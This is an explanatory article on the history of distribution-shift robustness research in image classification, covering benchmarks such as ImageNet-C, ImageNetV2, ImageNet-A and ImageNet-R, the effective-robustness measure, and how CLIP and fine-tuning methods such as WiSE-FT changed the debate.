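# Where distribution-shift robustness researchers went after foundation models arrived

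## What distribution-shift research was, and who did it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, a clinic might use a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to flag signs of damage in photographs of diabetic patients' retinas. If the classifier was trained on sharp, well-lit pictures but the clinic has an old camera and a dim room, accuracy may fall a long way, even though the disease and the task are the same. The laboratory's own test would not reveal the problem, because its test pictures are as sharp as its training pictures. Health-care providers in Thailand ran into trouble when they used laboratory-tuned retina classifiers in the field, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites this case as a reason to study such shifts.

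A model that keeps working under a change of this kind is robust. Basart's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), defines robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions". Between 2018 and 2021, a few overlapping groups, most of them around the University of California, Berkeley, built the tests that showed how far image classifiers fell short of it. Foundation models, which a developer trains once on very broad data for use in many tasks, then changed what was worth studying, and most of the researchers moved to other work.

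Nearly all the tests start from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers gathered candidates from Flickr and other image searches, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the ones that matched each label. Researchers train a model on one part of the collection, test it on another, and report its accuracy, the share of first guesses that are right. By 2018 the best models reached about 83%, and some people called ImageNet classifiers "superhuman".

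Researchers can test such a classifier on unfamiliar data in two ways. A synthetic shift alters existing test images, for example with noise, blur or simulated fog. A natural shift uses unmodified data, such as new photographs or drawings of the same objects. Much of the debate in the field was about whether results on synthetic shifts carry over to natural ones.

### ImageNet-C: synthetic damage

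Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University began with synthetic shifts. Their July 2018 paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced ImageNet-C and a smaller dataset, Icons-50, which tested classifiers on new styles of known objects. Its 2019 replacement, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, kept ImageNet-C and dropped Icons-50.

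ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity, for 75 in all. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a good score would then overstate how well a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen.

Most robustness research in vision at the time dealt with adversarial examples, tiny changes that an attacker computes in order to make a particular model fail. That is a worst case. ImageNet-C measures an average case, over damage that cameras and weather produce without any attacker. For a model f and a corruption c, the score is the corruption error:

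CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) ÷ Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Here E is the error rate and the sums run over the five severities s. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, adjusts for how difficult each corruption is, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, and is 100 for AlexNet by definition.

ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had a mean corruption error of 76.7, better than AlexNet's, but it also made fewer mistakes on clean pictures (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). So Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a second version of the score that first subtracts each model's clean error, leaving only the errors that the damage adds. On this relative measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of better architectures had made networks more accurate but about as robust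 as before. A much larger network, ResNeXt-101, did better, with a relative score of 80.1, and training ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures as well as ordinary ones cut its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3.

### ImageNetV2: the same test, made again

Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, also at Berkeley, worried instead that ImageNet scores might reflect the particular test pictures, since researchers had been tuning models against the same ones for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they built a new test set by following the original procedure. They took candidate images from Flickr, limited to uploads from a similar period, and showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 images with instructions modelled on the originals. An image's "selection frequency" was the share of workers who picked it as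 matching its label. For each class, they then drew ten images so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test set. This gave them 10,000 new photographs that should have been about as hard as the old ones.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on every widely used network. By the measure of past ImageNet competitions, the loss amounted to about five years of progress. Bad luck in the draw could not explain it, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point either way. What surprised people more was how orderly the drop was. The models kept almost the same ranking, and their scores lay close to a line:

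new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on the new test set, ImageNetV2. If this drop came from researchers fitting their models to the old test pictures, later models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old. Instead, they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues concluded that such overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop, though they admitted that their check would not detect a penalty that was equal for all models.

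Their preferred explanation was that the new images were slightly harder, and they showed how little it takes. They built three test sets from the same Flickr pool, all with correct labels, and varied only how strongly the workers had to agree:

- With frequencies matched to the original (average 0.73), accuracy fell by 11.8 points.
- With a floor of 0.7 for every image (average 0.85), it fell by 3.2 points.
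- With the most-selected images in each class (average 0.93), it rose by 2.1 points.

The choice of sampling rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the tested networks newer than AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT then found a flaw in the matching. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), they showed that selection frequency is a noisy measurement when only about ten workers see each image, and that this noise biases the matching in one direction. Their analogy uses a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, any fair coin that comes up heads every time has the same record as the rigged coins, but it is still fair. Similarly, an unfiltered Flickr image with a high measured frequency was more likely than an ImageNet image to have got it by luck. In the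 simplest model they work through, the replicated dataset is a mixture, with weight n/(n + α + β) on the true ImageNet distribution and the rest on raw Flickr, where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the Flickr pool. With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the values they use to illustrate the pool, about 29% of the weight falls on raw Flickr.

Recht's team had found average frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. Engstrom and colleagues then measured again with 40 workers per image and found 85.2% for the old and 80.7% for the new, so the new images were harder to recognise. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relays a further suggestion that the two sets differ in how many images have several valid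 labels.

The correction is a serious problem for anyone who cites the 11–14% drop as the accuracy models lose on a faithful copy of the original test set. It matters less for comparisons between models on ImageNetV2, which later work relied on, because every model is tested on the same slightly harder pictures.

### ImageNet-A: pictures chosen because a model fails

Hendrycks had meanwhile turned to natural images as well. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), he, Kevin Zhao, Steven Basart, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, which means making a test out of items that a chosen existing model gets wrong. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and deleted every one that a pair of ResNet-50 networks could classify correctly. They also limited how often any single confusion could recur, and graduate students picked clear, valid images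 from what was left. For dragonflies, the first filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925. These were then reduced to a shortlist of 1,452, from which the students chose 80. The finished set has 7,500 images.

The filtering was meant to remove pictures that a model can classify by a shortcut, such as guessing "cow" from green pasture. DenseNet-121, a network that played no part in the filtering, got about 2% of ImageNet-A right, while ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on normal pictures of the same classes. The students got about 90% on ImageNet-A. Existing data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images, raised accuracy by a few points at most. Ten times more training data added less than ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues thought better architectures looked more promising.

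### Effective robustness

By 2020 there were many test sets and many methods that claimed to improve robustness, usually on the evidence of a higher score on one of the sets. The line that Recht's team had found made that evidence look weak. If accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises predictably with accuracy on ImageNet, any method that makes a better classifier will score higher on ImageNetV2, with no special robustness involved. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to count only what lies above the line. They called the surplus effective robustness:

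ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model that scores x on the standard test. The team fitted β using only standard models, meaning those trained only on ordinary ImageNet, with no robustness method. They converted both accuracies to the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the range near 0% and 100%, then fitted a straight line. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect, with an r² of 1.00.

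Standard models that score 75% on ImageNet score about 63% on ImageNetV2, so β(75) = 63. A new model that scored 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 points. PNASNet, the top scorer on the original test in the 2019 study, scored higher on ImageNetV2, at 72%, but it also scored 83% on ImageNet. A version of it in the 2020 study had an effective robustness of only 0.2 points.

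A method can also raise ρ by making a model worse at everything, as long as the model loses less accuracy on the shifted test than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, τ, the change in a model's shifted accuracy after treatment. For example, on a test that scores a model on its worst answer among nearly identical video frames, models trained against adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the line predicted (ρ = 6.7), but 8.5 points less accurate than the untreated models (τ = −8.5).

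The study covered 204 models in 213 test conditions, a testbed about 100 times larger than earlier ones. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions included seven natural shifts and many synthetic ones, among them 38 types of corruption.

Most of the robustness methods did not help on the natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness to image corruptions (0.24), and its correlation with effective robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05. Models trained on much more data were the main exception, but their gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. One network trained on 300 million images from a Google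 collection had 1.1, but another trained on the same images had −0.23.

Taori's team tried to isolate the effect of data by cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size and, in another experiment, removing most of its classes. Accuracy fell each time, but effective robustness did not change. The number of images alone, at least at ImageNet's scale, therefore did not seem to determine effective robustness. The larger collections differed from ImageNet in kind as well as size, and the team could not tell which difference was responsible for their effect on robustness.

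ImageNet-A behaved differently from the other natural shifts. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The filtering had produced a test that was very hard for one generation of models and soon much easier for the next. The team cited the SWAG test as a precedent from language research. The best model scored 59% on SWAG when it was published, and a new model, BERT, scored 86% two months later.

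Taori and colleagues forecast that larger datasets would bring diminishing returns and that progress on natural shifts would "likely require new algorithmic ideas". In their conclusion, they also called for a better understanding of how training data affects robustness. People quote this part of the forecast less, but it held up better once OpenAI released CLIP, its 2021 model trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web.

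### ImageNet-R and the dispute over augmentation

Hendrycks and a larger team disagreed, drawing on a new dataset called ImageNet-R. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's creators had told annotators to leave out such images. The team searched Flickr for phrases like "lighthouse cartoon", had Mechanical Turk workers confirm the matches, and checked the images by hand. The renditions are real images that nobody altered for the test, so the dataset is a natural shift by the field's definition.

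The same paper introduced an augmentation method called DeepAugment. It alters the internals of a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, for instance by zeroing or negating some of its weights, and then passes each training picture through it. The resulting picture is distorted but recognisable, and the classifier trains on it along with the original. AugMix, an earlier method by an overlapping team, chains simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its colours. The error rates below come from experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues.

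| Model | Error on ordinary pictures, same 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| + pretraining on ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| + AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Augmentation cut the error by more than ten points and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, while ten times more labelled data cut the error by only about one point. Hendrycks and colleagues called this clear evidence against the hypothesis, which they attributed to the Taori study, that robustness methods "cannot help with natural distribution shifts". They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, which supported using synthetic tests as stand-ins for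 real conditions.

Taori's team responded by running ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models in their own testbed. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R, so the two groups agreed on the central fact, and their disagreement did not come from the choice of measure. But the same models had an effective robustness of about zero on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs much like those in ImageNet. ImageNet-R changes texture and style, which DeepAugment scrambles during training. Whether someone concludes that augmentation works therefore depends on which of the two datasets they take as the model case of a natural shift.

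Hendrycks's team also found evidence of the same limits. They trained shopfront classifiers on street pictures from North America and tested them on pictures from France. Error roughly doubled, from 27.2% to 56.7% for the plain ResNet-50, and no data augmentation helped much. On photographs of clothing with changed size, viewpoint or zoom, no method improved results beyond what its accuracy on unchanged photographs explained. The team concluded that no method they evaluated helped consistently.

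The dispute was partly about how strong the original claim had been. Hendrycks's team was replying to an early version of the Taori paper, "When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness", which went online in late 2019 with results on only two natural shifts, ImageNetV2 and a set of video frames. In the 2020 version, the claim is that there is "often little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural robustness, which a single counterexample does not refute. That version also includes a result that favours Hendrycks's team. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

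The role of data was harder to settle. The additional labelled images in the Hendrycks experiment came from the full ImageNet collection, and Taori and colleagues likewise found little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-R in several models trained on that collection. Models trained on a billion Instagram images did much better, reaching a ρ of up to 29 points on ImageNet-R in the Taori testbed, far more than any augmentation achieved. Hendrycks's team found that the same kind of pretraining cut one large network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post plenty of drawings and tattoos on Instagram. If the training images included many such renditions, ImageNet-R was hardly a shift for those models, and their high scores showed only that they had seen similar images before.

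Hendrycks's team set the Instagram result aside because of that possibility. Taori's team counted it, with a caveat, and wrote to the makers of the Instagram models to ask how common renditions were in the data. Neither team could inspect the images. The evidence in 2020 clearly showed that augmentation helped with texture changes and blur but did little for new photographs of ordinary scenes or for a change of country. Without knowing what the broad data contained, nobody could tell whether it made models robust or only made fewer things unfamiliar to them.

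### The groups in 2020

The ImageNetV2 and effective-robustness papers came from a group around Recht and Schmidt at Berkeley. Roelofs and Shankar worked on the ImageNetV2 paper, which lists its authors alphabetically. Shankar also worked on the effective-robustness paper, with Rohan Taori of Berkeley, Achal Dave of Carnegie Mellon University and Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain.

Hendrycks was the only person who worked on all three of ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Song and Steinhardt, both at Berkeley, and Basart, then at the University of Chicago, worked on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-R team also included Norman Mu and Saurav Kadavath of Berkeley and Justin Gilmer of Google. The MIT group that corrected ImageNetV2 was Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry. Steinhardt was their only co-author from outside MIT.

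The groups had close ties even though they disputed each other's findings. Steinhardt co-wrote both the correction to ImageNetV2 and the ImageNet-R paper that disputed the findings of Taori and colleagues. Taori and colleagues thank Steinhardt, Gilmer, Engstrom and Tsipras for helpful conversations. Schmidt had published with Mądry, Tsipras and Santurkar in 2018. To collect ImageNet-R, Hendrycks's team adapted the annotation interface that Recht's team had built for ImageNetV2.

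Their stated aims differed somewhat. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote of systems that people could deploy where safety is critical, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded their work. Recht and colleagues wanted to learn whether a decade of benchmark scores meant what researchers thought they meant, though they too named driving and medicine as areas where the answer mattered. The effective-robustness study had support from the US Office of Naval Research, the defence research agency DARPA, Siemens and Amazon. The team wrote that others might use their results to argue for dropping research on corruptions and adversarial examples, which they did not intend.

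## How CLIP changed the problem in 2021

The dispute of 2020 left open whether broad training data makes a model robust, and the models trained on Instagram pictures were the best evidence on either side. In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, which was a much better test case because it could classify ImageNet pictures well without any training on ImageNet.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP learns from the text that already accompanies pictures online, so nobody has to sort the pictures into classes. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers (vectors) of the same length. Training repeats four steps:

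1. Draw a large batch of image–text pairs at random. OpenAI's launch post, *CLIP*, gives the number of texts as 32,768.
2. Run every image through the image encoder and every text through the text encoder.
3. Compute the similarity of every image to every text, as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the two point the same way.
4. Adjust both networks so that each image becomes more similar to its own text and less similar to the others.

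In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues set out the penalty that training minimises. For image b, it is in essence:

−ln [ exp(s(b, b)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(b, k)/τ) ]

Here s(b, k) is the similarity of image b to text k, the sum runs over all texts in the batch, and τ is a scaling number the model learns. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text. Suppose a batch held three pairs, and s/τ was 3 for an image with its own text and 1 with each of the other two texts. The probability would be e³/(e³ + 2e), or 79%, and the penalty would be 0.24. A second term does the same for each text against all the images in the batch.

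OpenAI had first tried to train a network to produce the text from the image. Training it instead to pick the right text out of a batch was 4 to 10 times more efficient, judged by how well the model then classified ImageNet pictures.

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP encodes the texts and the picture as vectors and picks the class whose text is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot use because CLIP isn't trained on examples of the task. A new task requires only a new list of class names. The wording affects the result, so OpenAI averaged the vectors from 80 templates, including "a photo of a large dog" and "a photo of a little dog".

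### Results on shifted data

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts from the Taori study. They compared their best model with an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
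| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The other two sets consist of video frames. Averaged over all seven, the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy shrank by up to 75%. (OpenAI worked out this gap on matching classes. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so its 88.9% should not be read against the 76.2% for all 1,000.)

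The line that Recht's team fitted predicts that a model scoring 76.2% on ImageNet will score about 64% on ImageNetV2. CLIP's effective robustness, its margin above that prediction, was about 6 points, compared with about 2 for the better models trained on extra data in the 2020 study.

The largest figure in the table is the least informative, because the comparison model is a larger relative of the networks whose mistakes were used to choose the images in ImageNet-A. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, later compared CLIP with standard models of the same design. In one pair, both models used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a newer kind of network. The standard model scored 50.6% on ImageNet-A and CLIP 49.4%, but CLIP led on ImageNet-R (77.8% against 50.9%) and on sketches (48.5% against 38.1%). CLIP still had more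 effective robustness, because the standard model was far ahead on ImageNet itself (84.2% against 66.9%). In plain accuracy, CLIP's clear wins in this pair were on drawings and other renditions.

Some of the gain also came from letting testers choose the class names. An ImageNet model has no "person" class, so on one of the video sets, testers had to count predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as people. With CLIP they could write "person". Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on that set and 2.3 on ObjectNet.

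### What training on ImageNet took away

OpenAI's explanation was that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. A model that has never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet. But Radford and colleagues noted that CLIP could still exploit misleading patterns that appear both on the web and in the test sets, and that its robustness might come from the size and variety of its data or from learning with language.

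"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" also tested CLIP after adapting it to ImageNet, by keeping the image encoder fixed and fitting a new final layer on ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which the paper equates to roughly three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly, so CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of ImageNet, but it fell on ImageNet-A (by 1.9 points), sketches (2.8), ObjectNet (3.8) and, most of all, ImageNet-R (4.7).

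The CLIP team then varied the number of training images per class, from one up to the full set. With 16 per class, the retrained model matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets. The robustness advantage kept shrinking as they added images. They could not say with confidence why retraining raised accuracy by nine points on ImageNet but not on the shifted sets.

This was awkward for anyone who wanted to use CLIP, because the usual way to adapt a large model to a job is fine-tuning, that is, further training on examples from the job. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a cheap remedy, which they named WiSE-FT. The team included two of the four people behind ImageNetV2: Rebecca Roelofs, by then at Google, and Ludwig Schmidt, by then at the University of Washington. The method has two steps. First, fine-tune CLIP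 in the ordinary way. Then average the old and new models, weight by weight:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the weights of zero-shot CLIP, θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, and α for the share given to the fine-tuned model. The team recommended α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift in advance.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
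|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Final layer retrained | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT (all weights, α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the second row, retraining the final layer lowered shifted accuracy by less than one point. Effective robustness collapsed mainly because the line predicts much higher shifted accuracy for a model with 85% on ImageNet than for one with 77%, and retraining didn't produce that gain. Fine-tuning all the weights lowered shifted accuracy much more, by 12 points on ImageNet-A alone.

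WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of zero-shot CLIP and the fully fine-tuned model, beat both on average and on ImageNet, but it recovered only part of the effective robustness lost in fine-tuning. If we extend the 2019 line slightly to reach these scores, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is about 6 points for zero-shot CLIP, 1 for the fully fine-tuned model and 3 for WiSE-FT.

It is surprising that averaging the weights of zero-shot CLIP and a fine-tuned copy works, because averaging two networks trained separately from scratch normally produces one that performs no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight path between their weights. The two models also made different mistakes. Zero-shot CLIP was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones, so when they disagreed, the model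 better suited to the image tended to determine the combined prediction. Wortsman and colleagues showed this for the version that retrains only the final layer, where averaging weights amounts to averaging outputs. They left the explanation open for the version that retrains the whole network.

The WiSE-FT paper also found that ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning. Two fine-tuning runs with different learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 on shifted data. WiSE-FT removed most of this variation. On six further shifts, it beat plain fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points, including 6.2 on wildlife photographs from new places.

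In 2022 Wortsman, Schmidt and others followed WiSE-FT with "model soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same model. WiSE-FT preserves robustness gained in pretraining, but it cannot make a model robust if pretraining did not.

### Radford's case for dodging the problem

In July 2021 Alec Radford, the first author of the CLIP paper, gave an invited talk at a workshop on uncertainty and robustness at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In the abstract of *Some Thoughts on Generalization, Robustness, and their application with CLIP* (2021), he calls generalization to unfamiliar data very difficult and proposes to "dodge the problem altogether". He argues that if developers pretrain a model on large and highly varied data, the training set will include at least some relevant data for many examples that would be unlike anything an ordinary model was trained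 on, so the model will no longer need the "elusive" ability to handle what it has never seen.

Including unusual cases in the training data is different from solving generalization. A model that has seen only photographs must generalize to recognise a banana in embroidery, while one that has seen thousands of pieces of embroidered fruit doesn't need to. Both may get the same score on ImageNet-R, and for many users the difference doesn't matter. It does matter when the unusual case is also missing from the web. At the clinic with the old retina camera, a model's accuracy would depend on whether its training data included enough poor retina photographs, and 400 million pictures of other things might not help.

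OpenAI found that CLIP generalized poorly to images that its pretraining data did not cover. Its example was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is among the easiest tests in machine learning. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% right, against 99.75% for people. In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues called the hope that varied enough data will cover everything a "naive assumption". The WiSE-FT experiments also suggest this, since zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on the shifted satellite and wildlife pictures.

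The argument was still strong as engineering advice, because no robustness method of the previous three years had come close to CLIP on sketches or renditions. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues later traced the gains mainly to the diversity of the training data, as Radford's account would predict.

### Does effective robustness mislead?

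Schmidt and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped introduce effective robustness, later helped show that the measure fails when models have different training sets. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) object to using ImageNet as the only reference test.

An invented example shows the problem. Two models both score 60% on ImageNetV2. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 72% there. The line predicts 60% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is zero. The second was trained on captioned Flickr pictures and scores only 65% on ImageNet, which it wasn't trained on. The line predicts 52% for this model, so it appears to have 8 points of effective robustness. If the reference test came from the Flickr data instead, the second model would probably score higher on it than the first, and the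 first could then be the one that appears to have effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP-type models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image–text pairs. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

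Their correction uses both references at once. The predicted accuracy on shifted data becomes

logit β(x, y) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b

where x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, y its accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training data, and w₁, w₂ and b are numbers fitted to a large pool of models. Effective robustness is again whatever a model scores above the prediction, so a plane has replaced the line. To get the second test set, the team matched captions to ImageNet class names automatically and held out a balanced sample. The pool had just over 100 models for each comparison, some trained on ImageNet, some on image–text pairs and some on mixtures.

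CLIP's advantage nearly vanished. Average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to 0.0 for models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, an open collection of web images, and from 2.6 to 0.8 for the YFCC models. The predictions also became far more accurate. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained about 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R scores, while the two accuracies together explained 98%.

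The averages are near zero partly because the CLIP-type models were used to fit the plane. Models that the team downloaded and did not use in the fit are a better check. For those trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. They still had 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the plane does not account for everything. Models pretrained on LAION and then treated with WiSE-FT still had 4.7 points on average, but Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this because it is unclear what the "training data" of an averaged model is.

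The correction can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP, because it requires a test set that matches the training data, which OpenAI never released. The 75% figure has therefore not been recalculated. It is also unclear what the second reference measures. Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION pictures are close to one another compared with, for example, a set of only sketches. If a LAION test set contains a fair number of drawings, a model's score on it already reflects how well the model handles drawings, so controlling for that score removes some of the effect being studied.

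The accuracies still hold, and CLIP does recognise far more sketches than an ImageNet network with the same ImageNet score. But this no longer suggests an ability beyond what its training data would lead one to expect. Radford never claimed such an ability, so this fits his argument quite well.

No one seems to have rebutted Shi's result directly. Crabbé and colleagues, whose team at Apple included Vaishaal Shankar of the original effective-robustness group, acknowledge it but keep ImageNet as the reference because they want to study shifts away from ImageNet. Measured this way, they find, zero-shot CLIP models are "without doubt" more robust, and the advantage shrinks after fine-tuning but remains significant for almost all the pretraining sets. They report the same outcome with a simpler measure, shifted accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy, but Shi's objection applies to that measure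 too because it still depends on ImageNet accuracy.

More recent papers are divided in the same way. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the influence of the reference data as established. *AspectCLIP* (2026) repeats the original claim that CLIP is impressively robust to natural shifts, and supports its refinement with scores on ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R.

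### Noise, attacks and written words

Radford and colleagues had tested CLIP only on natural shifts. Wang and colleagues, including Dawn Song, who had worked on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, added three synthetic shifts, including ImageNet-C, and eleven kinds of adversarial attack. They confirmed the gains on natural shifts but suspected that these came partly from overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets. Across the synthetic shifts and attacks, however, CLIP models were on average 11.8 points less accurate than standard models of the same design.

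The 11.8-point deficit does not prove that noise or blur hurts CLIP more, because the CLIP models in these pairs start 14 to 17 points behind on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Wang and colleagues say that effective robustness was comparable and that the loss was in relative robustness, the plain difference in accuracy. They also left out the largest CLIP model, which produced OpenAI's headline figures. The safer conclusion is that CLIP's extra robustness was largely confined to natural shifts. The 2020 study had found that robustness to synthetic shifts seldom carried over to natural ones, and here robustness to natural shifts failed to carry over to synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data lacked artificially damaged pictures, which would again fit the idea that CLIP is robust to what it has seen.

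One of the attacks exposed a weakness that ordinary classifiers hardly have. Wang's team wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet picture. A standard ResNet-50 still got 68.7% right, while the CLIP version got 22.6% right and gave the written answer 40% of the time. The 46-point gap is too large to be explained by a difference in starting accuracy. CLIP learns to read as it learns to connect pictures with words, so "lorikeet" written on a photograph of a goldfinch counts as evidence for the wrong class.

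Newer CLIP-type models handle some of these shifts better, depending on their training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four models of the same size and design trained on different datasets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R all fell between 6.3% and 9.5%. They differed more on corrupted images, where the best model, trained on several high-quality sources, failed less than 30% of the time even at the highest severity. A model trained on a very large web collection without quality control gained little from the extra data.

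*CLIMP* (2026) argues that a network's design can matter more than the amount of training data. It reports that a model trained on about 12 million image-text pairs beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many. But that result comes from a single test, ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A built from objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Averaged over five test sets, the new design beat the best transformer in the comparison by 2.0 points.

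## From measuring robustness to building image–text datasets

Radford thought that broad training data explained CLIP's robustness, but CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in other ways too, and OpenAI had not isolated the cause. Ludwig Schmidt's group at the University of Washington set out to find it in 2022. By 2023 the group was building training datasets and scoring them with the old robustness tests.

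### What made CLIP robust

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes:

- the size of the training set
- the training distribution, meaning what kinds of images the set contains
- language during training (captions instead of class labels)
- language at test time (the written class descriptions)
- the contrastive loss (the penalty that CLIP's training minimises)

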